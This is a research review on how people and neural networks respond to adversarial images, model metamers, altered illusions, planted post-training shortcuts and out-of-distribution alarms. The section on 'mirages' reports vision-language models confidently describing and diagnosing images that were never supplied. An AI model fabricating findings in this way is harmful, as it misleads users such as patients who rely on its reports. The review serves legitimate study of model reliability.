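| Fooling image, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
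| Fooling image, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling image, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but asking "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Which of 8 static-like images fits the label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit, 9 labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a noisy corner, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D object, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

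The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone guessing at random on 48 pictures would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that a group of people guessing at random would score 45% on this measure. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of this task matched the network on even half the pictures.

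Both descriptions of the data are correct. Agreement of 10% is nearly five times what guessing would produce, so the pictures contain something that points people towards the network's label. But it is also far below the network's performance, since the network gave these labels with high confidence. Agreement also varied by image. One image looked like a chain-link fence, which was the network's label, but on 21 of the 48 images agreement was at or below chance.

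Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude features such as colour to rule out labels. For example, the network called one image with a bright orange curve a volcano, and "volcano" might easily be the only label in a random set that fits such a curve. In a new experiment, 200 people labelled ten of the images. Half of the people chose among four random labels, and the other half chose among four that all suited the picture, such as "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". On average, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random labels and 28.5% with the competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its label for each image, although it had all the competing labels to choose from.

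The researchers deliberately made this test hard by choosing competing labels that, to their eye, resembled the pictures. The results still show that the cue people found in the image fits many categories, while the network's answer depended on something more specific.

For images that had fooled at least nine out of ten networks, people's agreement with the networks was also well above chance when the other labels were random and slightly below chance when they were competing labels. This complicates a conjecture by Zhou and Firestone that people will tend to find a resemblance to the target in any visible attack that works on many networks, provided those networks recognise ordinary objects as well as people do. Whether people find a resemblance evidently depends on which other labels they can choose. Participants agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks, so they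 weren't simply baffled by the pictures. When a network confidently classified newly made images resembling television static, people's choices matched the network's no more often than chance.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A standard classifier always has to pick a label, so its output can't show this difference. The people in their experiments also had to choose a label from a list, even those asked "What is this?", so their answers show which object a picture most resembled, not what they believed it was.

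### Changes that alter what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a much larger effect by making the perturbations with adversarially trained networks. They showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each, with no noise afterwards. The participants then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, which always included the original category.

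The perturbations had an L2 size of up to 30, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of 30 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture would move each one by about 20 of its 255 steps. This is small in that random noise of the same size hardly affects recognition, but it is far larger than the 2-step changes that Veerabadran and colleagues used.

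At this size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size made with a standard network had almost no effect, and neither did mixing in part of a real photograph from the target category. The size of the change therefore can't explain the result, and the kind of network used to find the change must matter a great deal.

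The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described may explain why. An attacker can change a standard network's answer by altering only these features. To fool an adversarially trained network, the attacker has to alter more robust cues, many of which people evidently use too. People still needed perturbations about twice as large as the network did for the same disruption.

This effect changes what people say the picture shows, whereas the omelette experiment found a bias of a few points. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on an extremely short glimpse. The researchers recorded only which category people chose, not how sure they were, so it isn't known whether the participants were as confident as a fooled network.

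Whether the participants were wrong is also debatable. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error if it differs from the category of the original photograph. But if a perturbation adds a beak and feathers to a dog, "bird" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem about their own images and replied that people with enough time still gave the original label. That reply doesn't work when the perturbation changes the label people give at every viewing time tested. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people and these networks respond to the same changes than that they make the same mistake.

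### Images that only the network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for images that are equivalent for a network but not for people, the opposite of adversarial examples. They call these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart.

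To make one, they adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a photograph did, much as Ilyas and colleagues had made their robustified pictures. The two images could differ by any amount. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so all the later layers match too, and the network gives the adjusted noise the same label as the photograph, with nearly the same confidence.

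About 20 people in each experiment saw such images, each followed by a noise mask, and sorted them into 16 categories. They recognised images matched at early layers, but their accuracy on images matched at the last layers of standard networks was close to the 6% expected from guessing. Many of those images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. So did networks trained on the repainted pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used to reduce reliance on texture, so texture bias doesn't explain the failure. People also failed to recognise spoken words in sounds generated the same way from speech-recognition networks.

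Adversarial training made the images considerably easier for people to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Gaziv and colleagues used networks trained in a similar way and found that people responded strongly to the same changes as the networks. These results are compatible because a network can share some of people's cues and lack others. Suppose a network recognises birds only by beaks and feathers, while people also use the outline of the body. Replacing the beak and feathers would affect both the network and people. The network could still classify an image of randomly scattered beaks and feathers as a bird, but people would see a jumble.

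Much of the mismatch was specific to individual networks. Other networks generally failed to recognise images matched at the late layers of a standard ResNet50, and the images that people found easier to recognise were usually easier for other networks too. In this respect the images resemble Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled only the network he had made them for.

People might have such blind spots too, different for each person. Feather and colleagues couldn't test this, because making a metamer requires access to the observer's internal activity. They argue that these blind spots aren't inevitable, since changes to a network's training and design reduced them. A newer method, *MAME* (2026), explores metamers using people's own responses as feedback, so it doesn't need that access.

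### Shared cues and shared mechanisms

The experiments with flipped perturbations and reversed questions are good evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns in photographs. They are much weaker evidence about whether brains and networks process those patterns in the same way, because two systems can use the same cue by entirely different means. A person and a light meter, for example, both respond to brightness but detect it differently.

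Veerabadran and colleagues provide some evidence that a shared design does not explain why people and networks are fooled by the same images. They compared perturbations from convolutional networks, whose structure loosely resembles that of the visual cortex, with perturbations from transformers, which compare distant parts of a picture directly. People's choices matched the convolutional networks' perturbations 51.5% of the time and the transformers' 52.5% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people had to choose between the two kinds, they found the transformers' pictures more like the target about 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, whatever the network's design.

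The brain's feedback connections may be one reason people resist most adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues used networks that pass signals only forwards, and a very brief exposure limits how much the brain can use its feedback. They suggest that this may be why people were fooled at 63 milliseconds but generally not with unlimited time. They also suggest that people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that researchers can't find using networks without feedback. The results of Gaziv and colleagues fit the second idea a little better, because their perturbations kept working at longer viewing times. However, those perturbations also came from a network without feedback, and neither experiment manipulated feedback directly.

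Networks that predict brain activity well can still respond to images differently from people. Four of the first five image networks that Feather and colleagues tested ranked among the top 11 on a standard benchmark for predicting brain activity, yet people couldn't recognise the late-layer metamers of any of them. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses networks fitted to brain scans, mainly in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It reports that targeted perturbations reveal brain-like response patterns in adversarially trained networks but not in standard ones. This agrees with Gaziv and colleagues' behavioural results, but it concerns models of the brain's responses, not what people see.

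A more direct test of whether people and networks are fooled by the same images is to compare their errors one picture at a time. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the pictures even if their errors are unrelated (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two observers actually agree on 84% of the pictures, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

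*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2026) reports that studies using decision variable correlation find that adversarially robust networks still make different errors from people. It also cites evidence that such networks may not use human-like features unless researchers explicitly train them to. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes the same claim in its title.

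Ordinary distortions give similar results. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares networks with about 83,000 human answers to the same photographs, altered in twelve ways such as lower contrast, rotation and added noise. From which categories each observer confuses, and in which direction, it concludes that people and networks have different built-in tendencies. People also differ from one another, and *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) brings out those differences with images on the boundaries between a network's categories. An average over many participants, like the 60% in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, can therefore hide images that mislead some people and not others.

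## Do current vision-language and language models answer from the input or from habit?

When a picture contradicts a familiar fact, the leading vision-language models of 2024 and 2025 often gave the familiar answer. These models combine a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers, with a language model trained on a vast amount of text. They can answer a question by examining the picture or by giving the usual answer to such questions about such pictures. Both methods give "two" when asked how many legs an ordinary chicken has, so researchers tell them apart by using pictures for which the usual answer is false or by leaving the picture out.

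### Pictures that only look like illusions

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, took ten well-known illusions and made a look-alike of each that lacks the illusory effect. In his version of the Müller-Lyer drawing, one line really is longer than the other, by a wide margin. He replaced the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit with a picture of an ordinary duck. He also made simpler control pictures for nine of the ten, to check that a model could answer the basic question.

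He showed the pictures to eight models in December 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the genuine illusions best, but they also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions. The results with the neutral question are better evidence, because that phrase was false for the look-alikes and some of the extra errors may have come from accepting a misleading question.

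The other five models misclassified fewer look-alikes as illusions, but they also got many of the controls wrong. Ullman doesn't count their results as a success, because a model that always gave the same answer, such as "the blue line is longer", would be right about half the time.

He had not expected the three leading models to describe some of the controls as illusions too. Two plain blocks and a question about which is brighter could be enough to cause the error, which shows that a picture need not closely resemble a famous illusion. Ten illusions with one look-alike each are too few to estimate how often this happens in general.

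Ullman suggests that the models match a picture to similar ones from their training. Wang and Wang offer much the same hypothesis about their own altered illusions.

### Animals with an extra leg

Illusions are a special case because text about them usually explains the trick. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used more ordinary subjects in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. They made counterfactual images by editing familiar ones so that the familiar answer was no longer true. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

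| Subject | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Car and shoe logos | Altered number of stripes, circles or similar parts | 6.13% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |

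The average over these six subjects is about 11%. Vo and colleagues report 17.05% because they also include optical illusions, for which they averaged the original and reversed versions.

All five models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. This shows that they knew the subjects, but not that they could count, because remembering the usual number gives the same answer as counting. On the edited pictures, 94% of the wrong answers about animals were the animal's normal number of legs. Poor counting could produce the usual number by accident, since most edits changed the count by only one, but random miscounts should go in both directions.

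Removing the background gives more direct evidence. For the animals, this meant cropping the picture to the lower half, where the legs were. Across all the subjects, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers matching the usual number fell from 76% to 35%. The parts to be counted were still there, so something in the rest of the picture had been prompting the usual answer. The models still got most questions wrong, which suggests they were also poor at counting.

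The patterned grids show that the misleading cue doesn't have to come from memory. The researchers invented these grids, in which the number of circles or tally marks in each cell depends on the cell's distance from the edge, except for one cell that breaks the rule. When the models miscounted that cell, 56% of their answers were the number that fit the pattern.

Tests on six illusions altered to reverse the correct answer gave results similar to Ullman's. The models averaged 78% on the original illusions and 24% on the reversed ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, scoring 43% on the originals and 66% on the reversed versions.

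Vo and colleagues also asked o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to state their confidence, which averaged 91%, while their accuracy over five repetitions averaged 18%. The models gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time, so their consistency did not indicate that they were right. Stated confidence differs from an image classifier's softmax probability because the model produces it as a second answer.

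The researchers examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model whose internal activity they could read, to find out where the information about the extra leg gets lost. A simple classifier trained on the vision encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy. The full model was right 50% of the time because it almost always answered "four". A simple classifier trained on the last layer of the language model still reached 89%, so the information got through most of the network but didn't determine the answer.

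Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects, but two things weaken this conclusion. An image generator had edited the five-legged pictures an extra time, so the simple classifier may have detected traces of that editing, which would itself be a shortcut. The full model also told four plain rectangles from five with only 66% accuracy, although a simple classifier on its encoder reached 99%. No familiar fact about rectangles could have overridden the count, so the language model evidently makes poor use of the encoder's information even when nothing conflicts with it.

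### The same comparison with and without the illusion

A model may get a reversed illusion wrong because it recalls the famous answer or because it can't detect the difference. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes with VI-Probe, a test covering 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation.

The main comparison uses four versions of each illusion. In the Müller-Lyer case, the original shows two equal lines with arrowheads. The reversed version keeps the arrowheads but makes the lines unequal, with ten sizes of difference. Two matched controls show the same equal and unequal lines without arrowheads. They require the same judgement about length but don't look like a famous illusion.

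Each picture also comes with two opposite questions, such as "Are the two lines the same length?" and "Are they different?" A model scores only if it answers both correctly, which exposes models that favour one word. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model tested, gave the same answer to both questions in 47% of cases.

To compare the fall in accuracy on illusions with the fall on controls, Sun and colleagues define the illusion multiplier:

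R = |A(original illusion) − A(reversed illusion)| / (|A(original control) − A(reversed control)| + 0.001)

A is the accuracy on each kind of picture, as a fraction, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 points on the illusions and 44 on the controls, so its R is 1.97. The table shows six of the fifteen models.

| Model | Original illusion | Reversed illusion | Original control | Reversed control | R |
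|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.69% | 23.14% | 88.97% | 30.34% | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

Memorized answers can account for only part of GPT-5's 87-point fall on reversed illusions. If they were the only cause, GPT-5 should have done about equally well on both kinds of control, which contain no famous picture, but it got nearly half of the reversed controls wrong. Some of the differences may have been too small for it to detect, or it may tend to answer "same" when the evidence is weak. Either problem would also cause errors on the reversed illusions.

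The arrowheads and similar patterns still lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 48 points when the correct answer had changed, but by only 5 when the famous answer remained correct. Recalling the famous answer would produce this gap. The gap is not quite proof of recall, because a model that answers "same" whenever it is unsure would show a similar one if the patterns made the comparison harder.

Sun and colleagues explain the other families differently. They attribute the Qwen models' errors mainly to weak vision, since these models also did poorly on the reversed controls. For Claude Opus 4.1, they take an R close to 1 as a sign that memory and perception compete. A simpler explanation is that the patterns made every comparison harder, because they lowered the model's accuracy by about 21 points whether or not the famous answer was correct.

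A low R is also hard to interpret on its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both have a low R, but Haiku did reasonably well on the controls, while Qwen failed almost nine in ten of the reversed ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that Haiku relies more on the picture than on memory, because it did slightly better on reversed illusions than on originals.

The averages cast doubt on this. Suppose a model's answers don't depend on whether the lines are equal. If it always answers "same", it scores 100% on the originals and 0% on the reversed versions, which averages to 50%. If it picks an answer at random but answers the opposite question consistently, it scores about 50% on each. No such model can be expected to average more than 50%.

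None of the fifteen models averaged more than 50% on the illusions. GPT-5 and Haiku both averaged 48.09%, so Haiku's more even scores are no evidence that it detected the difference. It may just have had a weaker bias towards answering "same". On the controls, all but one model averaged above 50%, with GPT-5 at 74% and Haiku at 73%. So the models could often make the comparison without the surrounding pattern, but overall they showed no sign of doing so with it.

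Results on individual illusions can differ from this overall result. Qwen3-VL-235B got all of the original Müller-Lyer pictures right and 99% of the reversed ones, so it could distinguish equal from unequal lines. On the Ebbinghaus illusion, where surrounding circles affect how large a central circle looks, it got every original right and every reversed version wrong.

Sun and colleagues also showed the models the Ebbinghaus illusion with its two central circles deleted. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini still answered every time that the central circles were the same size. The Claude and Qwen models never gave that answer. The required format allowed only "yes" or "no", so the models had no proper way to reply that there was nothing to compare.

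### Descriptions of images that nobody provided

Models can make the same error when they are free to reply that something is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures, across 20 subjects including medicine, geography and everyday scenes. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers counted a reply as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing.

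On average, the models did this more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind developers commonly use in tests, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time. The study included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without providing any images. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails and nobody notices, a patient could receive an alarming diagnosis that isn't based on an image.

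Asadi and colleagues suggest that training encourages this behaviour because a question's text often contains enough information to predict the answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds that ordinary training never covers how to respond to a blank or unrelated image. Its training method eliminated mirages for blank images, but some remained when the model received a real image of the right kind that wasn't the one the question was about. The model also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

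A model that produces mirages may still use images when it has them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, so researchers have to compare its answers with and without one. Asadi and colleagues made this comparison on six standard tests of visual understanding. On average, a model's accuracy without images was 70% to 80% of its accuracy with them.

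This ratio overstates how much the model gets from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a test on microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 62% with them, a ratio of 71%. Guessing among five options would give 20%. Subtracting that from both figures leaves 24 and 42 points, so the text of the questions still accounts for 57% of the model's score above chance.

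Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on questions from ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed every leading vision-language model tested and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Something in the wording of the questions and answer options must predict the correct answer. This is a shortcut feature, like the hospital in the pneumonia X-rays, and using it again raises a model's score on the ordinary test.

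Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy in most categories. The researchers infer that a model that acts as if it had an image can use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. They acknowledge that they did not observe this mechanism. The instruction to guess may also have led the model to reason less carefully, which would lower its accuracy even if it used the same patterns.

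Another of their tests is better evidence that the models do use images. They deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each test. A model that ignored images and repeated its earlier answers would get all the remaining questions wrong. With images, GPT-5.1 got 67% of the remaining questions right on MMMU-Pro, a test of 30 academic subjects, so it must have been using the images there. It got 76% on the full test.

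GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 62% to 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The remaining questions are a biased sample, because all three models had answered them wrong from the text alone. The low score suggests that GPT-5.1 often relied on the text over the image when the two conflicted, but it is a poor estimate of how well the model understands microscope images in general.

### Shortcuts in text

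Language models can also give a familiar answer to an altered question when no image is involved. Ullman compares his look-alikes to earlier research on a puzzle in which a farmer has to take a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can't carry all three at once. In the altered version, the boat can carry all three, so there is nothing to solve, but many language models treated it like the original.

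Such examples depend on text that the models had already seen. To control the correlation, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts during post-training in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. Post-training is the further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. In one set of examples about short documents, only the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. In a set of arithmetic problems, the correct answers were between 1 and 5. The researchers planted the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples.

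The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on answers marked as good or bad. They repeated this for nine planted patterns at two levels, which produced 162 trained models.

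More examples with the planted pattern often lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. Accuracy fell most clearly when every preferred answer to the document questions was "no answer". In arithmetic, it often stayed about the same or rose slightly. DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning in arithmetic. On most of the document questions, supervised fine-tuning was more accurate, at about 40% to 48% compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO.

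These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than the word-overlap experiments, which included sentence pairs where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. A language model that writes its own answer can follow a planted pattern and still be right, for example by adding an unnecessary date to a correct reply. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the pattern. The experiment also had no version with 0% planted examples, so it can't show how much harm the first 10% did.

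A model could also use a sentence's grammar as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) concerns spurious correlations between syntax and subject area. If most geography questions in the training data share a grammatical pattern, a model could treat that pattern as a sign that a question is about geography. Putting unrelated or meaningless words into the same pattern would create a cue conflict, and a geographical answer would suggest that the model relied on the grammar.

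### Larger and newer models

A larger model can store more facts, but a stored fact isn't useful when a picture contradicts it. Vo and colleagues compared two pairs of openly available models on their counterfactual images and illusions.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Answers matching the usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12 billion | 12.15% | 58.96% |
| Pixtral-Large | 124 billion | 13.60% | 72.31% |
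| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 16.62% | 52.56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 billion | 13.87% | 67.94% |

The larger model gave the usual answer more often in both pairs, but it was not consistently more or less accurate. Two pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

The kind of training seems to matter more than size. Moondream-2B has only 2 billion parameters, but its developers trained it to mark the position of each object it counts. It averaged 33% on the whole test, compared with 17% for the five leading models, and 74% on the animal questions, compared with their 2%. Having to point to each leg presumably makes it harder to answer from a remembered fact.

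VI-Probe's results on model size are also mixed. Among the Qwen3-VL models, the 8-billion-parameter model got 33% of the reversed illusions right, the 32-billion model 16%, and the 235-billion model 23%. In the older Qwen2.5-VL family, the smallest model did worst on every kind of picture, so a model can also be too small to do the task. Shuieh and colleagues thought larger models might be more robust to planted shortcuts but found the evidence inconclusive.

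Newer versions don't all change in the same direction either. On the size illusions in VI-Probe, GPT-4o got 70% of the originals and 21% of the reversed versions right, while GPT-5 got 98% and 2%, so the newer model favoured the famous answer more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 87% and 12%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60% and 41%, so here the newer model favoured it less. The average of the two scores was between 45% and 51% for all four models, so neither change shows that the newer model was much better at comparing sizes.

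GPT-5 averaged 31% accuracy on the images of Vo and colleagues, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1. Much of the gain came from chess pieces, where it reached 85%, but it answered only 5% of the questions about extra legs correctly. Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model could have higher mirage rates than older ones.

The newest models in VI-Probe were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The newest in the mirage study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Neither study tested the later models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. The GPT and Claude models changed in opposite directions between versions, so the older scores are a poor basis for predicting how these later models would do.

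## Can a system notice that a cue has come apart from what it stood for?

People usually catch an illusion by making a second measurement that the misleading cue doesn't affect. Someone who suspects that a mask is hollow can touch it or walk closer. A ruler shows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal in length because the arrowheads don't affect it. An image classifier gets a single picture and can't touch, move or measure anything. Any warning has to come from the numbers it computes for that picture, from another model, or from tools that someone gives it.

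### When to stop averaging two cues

Every cue is a little inaccurate, so two cues to the same property rarely agree exactly. The usual way to combine them is to weight each estimate by its reliability, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks reported that people who judged an object's height by both sight and touch combined the two senses in nearly this way. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the rule is

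combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose sight gives a height of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and touch gives 16 with a standard deviation of 2. The reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the combined estimate is 14/1.25, or 11.2. Its standard deviation is 0.89, smaller than that of either sense alone. It would still be 0.89 if touch had given 10 or 100, because its formula doesn't include the gap between the estimates. An observer who always averages therefore becomes more certain with every added cue, however much the cues disagree.

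A large gap between the two senses' estimates is a warning sign. If both senses are measuring the same height and their errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. A gap of 6 is 2.7 times as large, and errors alone would produce one at least that big only about 0.7% of the time. The hand is probably touching a different object from the one in view.

How probable this is depends on how often sight and touch concern different objects. In 2007 Konrad Körding and colleagues modelled this as an inference about causes, in which people who see a flash and hear a sound also judge whether both came from the same place. The same calculation works for sight and touch. If the true difference in height between different objects has a standard deviation of 10, a gap of 6 between the two estimates is 6.7 times as likely with two objects as with one.

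| Chance of two objects beforehand | After a gap of 6 | After a gap of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 26% | 96% |
| 1% | 6% | 83% |

An observer whose two senses have almost never diverged will keep averaging them after a gap of 6, much as people keep seeing the hollow mask as convex.

A standard classifier adds the contributions of all its cues into one score for each label, without comparing the cues with one another. If sand adds 5 to the score for "camel" and a cow's outline subtracts 4, the result is 1, the same as when two weak cues for "camel" add 0.5 each. If the only other label is "cow", with a score of 0, the classifier's confidence in "camel" is 73% in both cases, although the cues conflict only in the first.

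### Low confidence as an alarm

The simplest alarm sends an input to a person whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Researchers use the same method to detect whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. They usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, which would ideally be zero.

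Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence measures how sure a classifier is about which label to choose, not whether the input is familiar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may be very confident about an aeroplane that happens to have a feature the network uses to separate the two.

Their experiments found that alarms based on a network's output make errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so an uncertain output is reasonable even though the photographs are familiar. The alarms separated these photographs from unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. On average across 14 networks, over 60% of unfamiliar images failed to trigger such alarms.

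The problem also occurs with text. BART, a language model with 96.3% accuracy on the sentence pairs of MNLI, failed to reject more than 95% of the examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other datasets. The SNLI result is less serious because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as MNLI, so a model might classify its examples correctly.

The alarm fails for the classifiers that rely most heavily on the shortcut, because its ability to catch a cue conflict depends on how much the classifier uses the core feature. In the earlier example of a 95% background cue and a 90% shape cue, a reasoner who uses both is 99.4% confident when they agree and 68% when they conflict. A 90% confidence threshold would therefore catch every conflict, but it would also stop 14% of ordinary photographs. A classifier that uses only the background is equally confident about cows and camels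 on sand, so no threshold can separate them.

### Distance from the training data

An alarm can instead measure how far an input is from the training examples. A network's last hidden layer represents each picture as a list of numbers, often called its features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features are from the average for the nearest category, relative to how much the training pictures vary. For a single feature with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a picture with the value 7 is at a distance of 2.

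Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested alarms of both types on networks trained with Waterbirds pictures. In one version of the training set, 70% of each kind of bird appeared on the matching background. The researchers then showed the networks land and water scenes that contained the shortcut but no birds. For comparison, they used three collections of unrelated pictures, including photographs of house numbers. The table gives the share of pictures that wrongly passed as familiar.

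| Alarm | Scenes without birds | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 74.68% | 47.53% |
| Energy score, computed from the scores before softmax | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.35% | 0.80% |
| Gram matrices, which compare how features occur together | 58.25% | 0.65% |

The two alarms based on features flagged nearly all the unrelated pictures but missed most of the empty scenes. An empty lake looks much like the background of many training pictures, so a measure of unfamiliarity has little to detect. The networks also tended to label these scenes by their backgrounds, classifying 93.9% of the water scenes as "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes as "landbird".

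The correlation in the training data explains only part of this failure. Ming and colleagues trained networks with each kind of bird split evenly between land and water, so the background carried no information about the label, yet 59.89% of the empty scenes passed the energy alarm. The figure rose to 74.39% when 90% of the birds were on the matching background, but it varied by about 12 points between the four networks in each setting, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The 60% is harder to dismiss. It suggests that many empty scenes pass simply because scenery is familiar, which breaking the correlation between background and label would not fix.

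A second test used photographs of celebrities. The networks learned to tell grey hair from other hair, and most of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. When the researchers then showed them photographs of bald men, the networks classified 86.5% as grey-haired, and the Mahalanobis alarm missed 78.75% of the photographs.

Ming and colleagues also prove that pictures like these can produce any level of confidence. In their model, a classifier adds up evidence from the core feature and from the shortcut. An input without the core feature gets nothing from the first part, so if the two labels are equally common, its probability for one label is

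1 / (1 + e^(−2βs)),

where s is the strength of the shortcut in the input and β is how heavily the classifier relies on it. With β = 1, a shortcut strength of 1.47 gives 95% and a strength of 3 gives 99.8%. A classifier that used only the core feature would give 50%. The theorem proves that such inputs exist but doesn't estimate how common they are, which is why the experiments are needed.

These experiments cover cases where the shortcut appears without the object. A cue conflict, such as a waterbird in a forest, should be at least as hard to detect by distance, because the training set contains many waterbirds and many forests. If the network's features mostly describe the forest, they will be close to the average features for landbirds.

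### Why a better distance is hard to find

Distance can also fail when no shortcut is involved. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then measured how well the Mahalanobis distance separated photographs of dogs from the familiar categories. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so their features overlapped.

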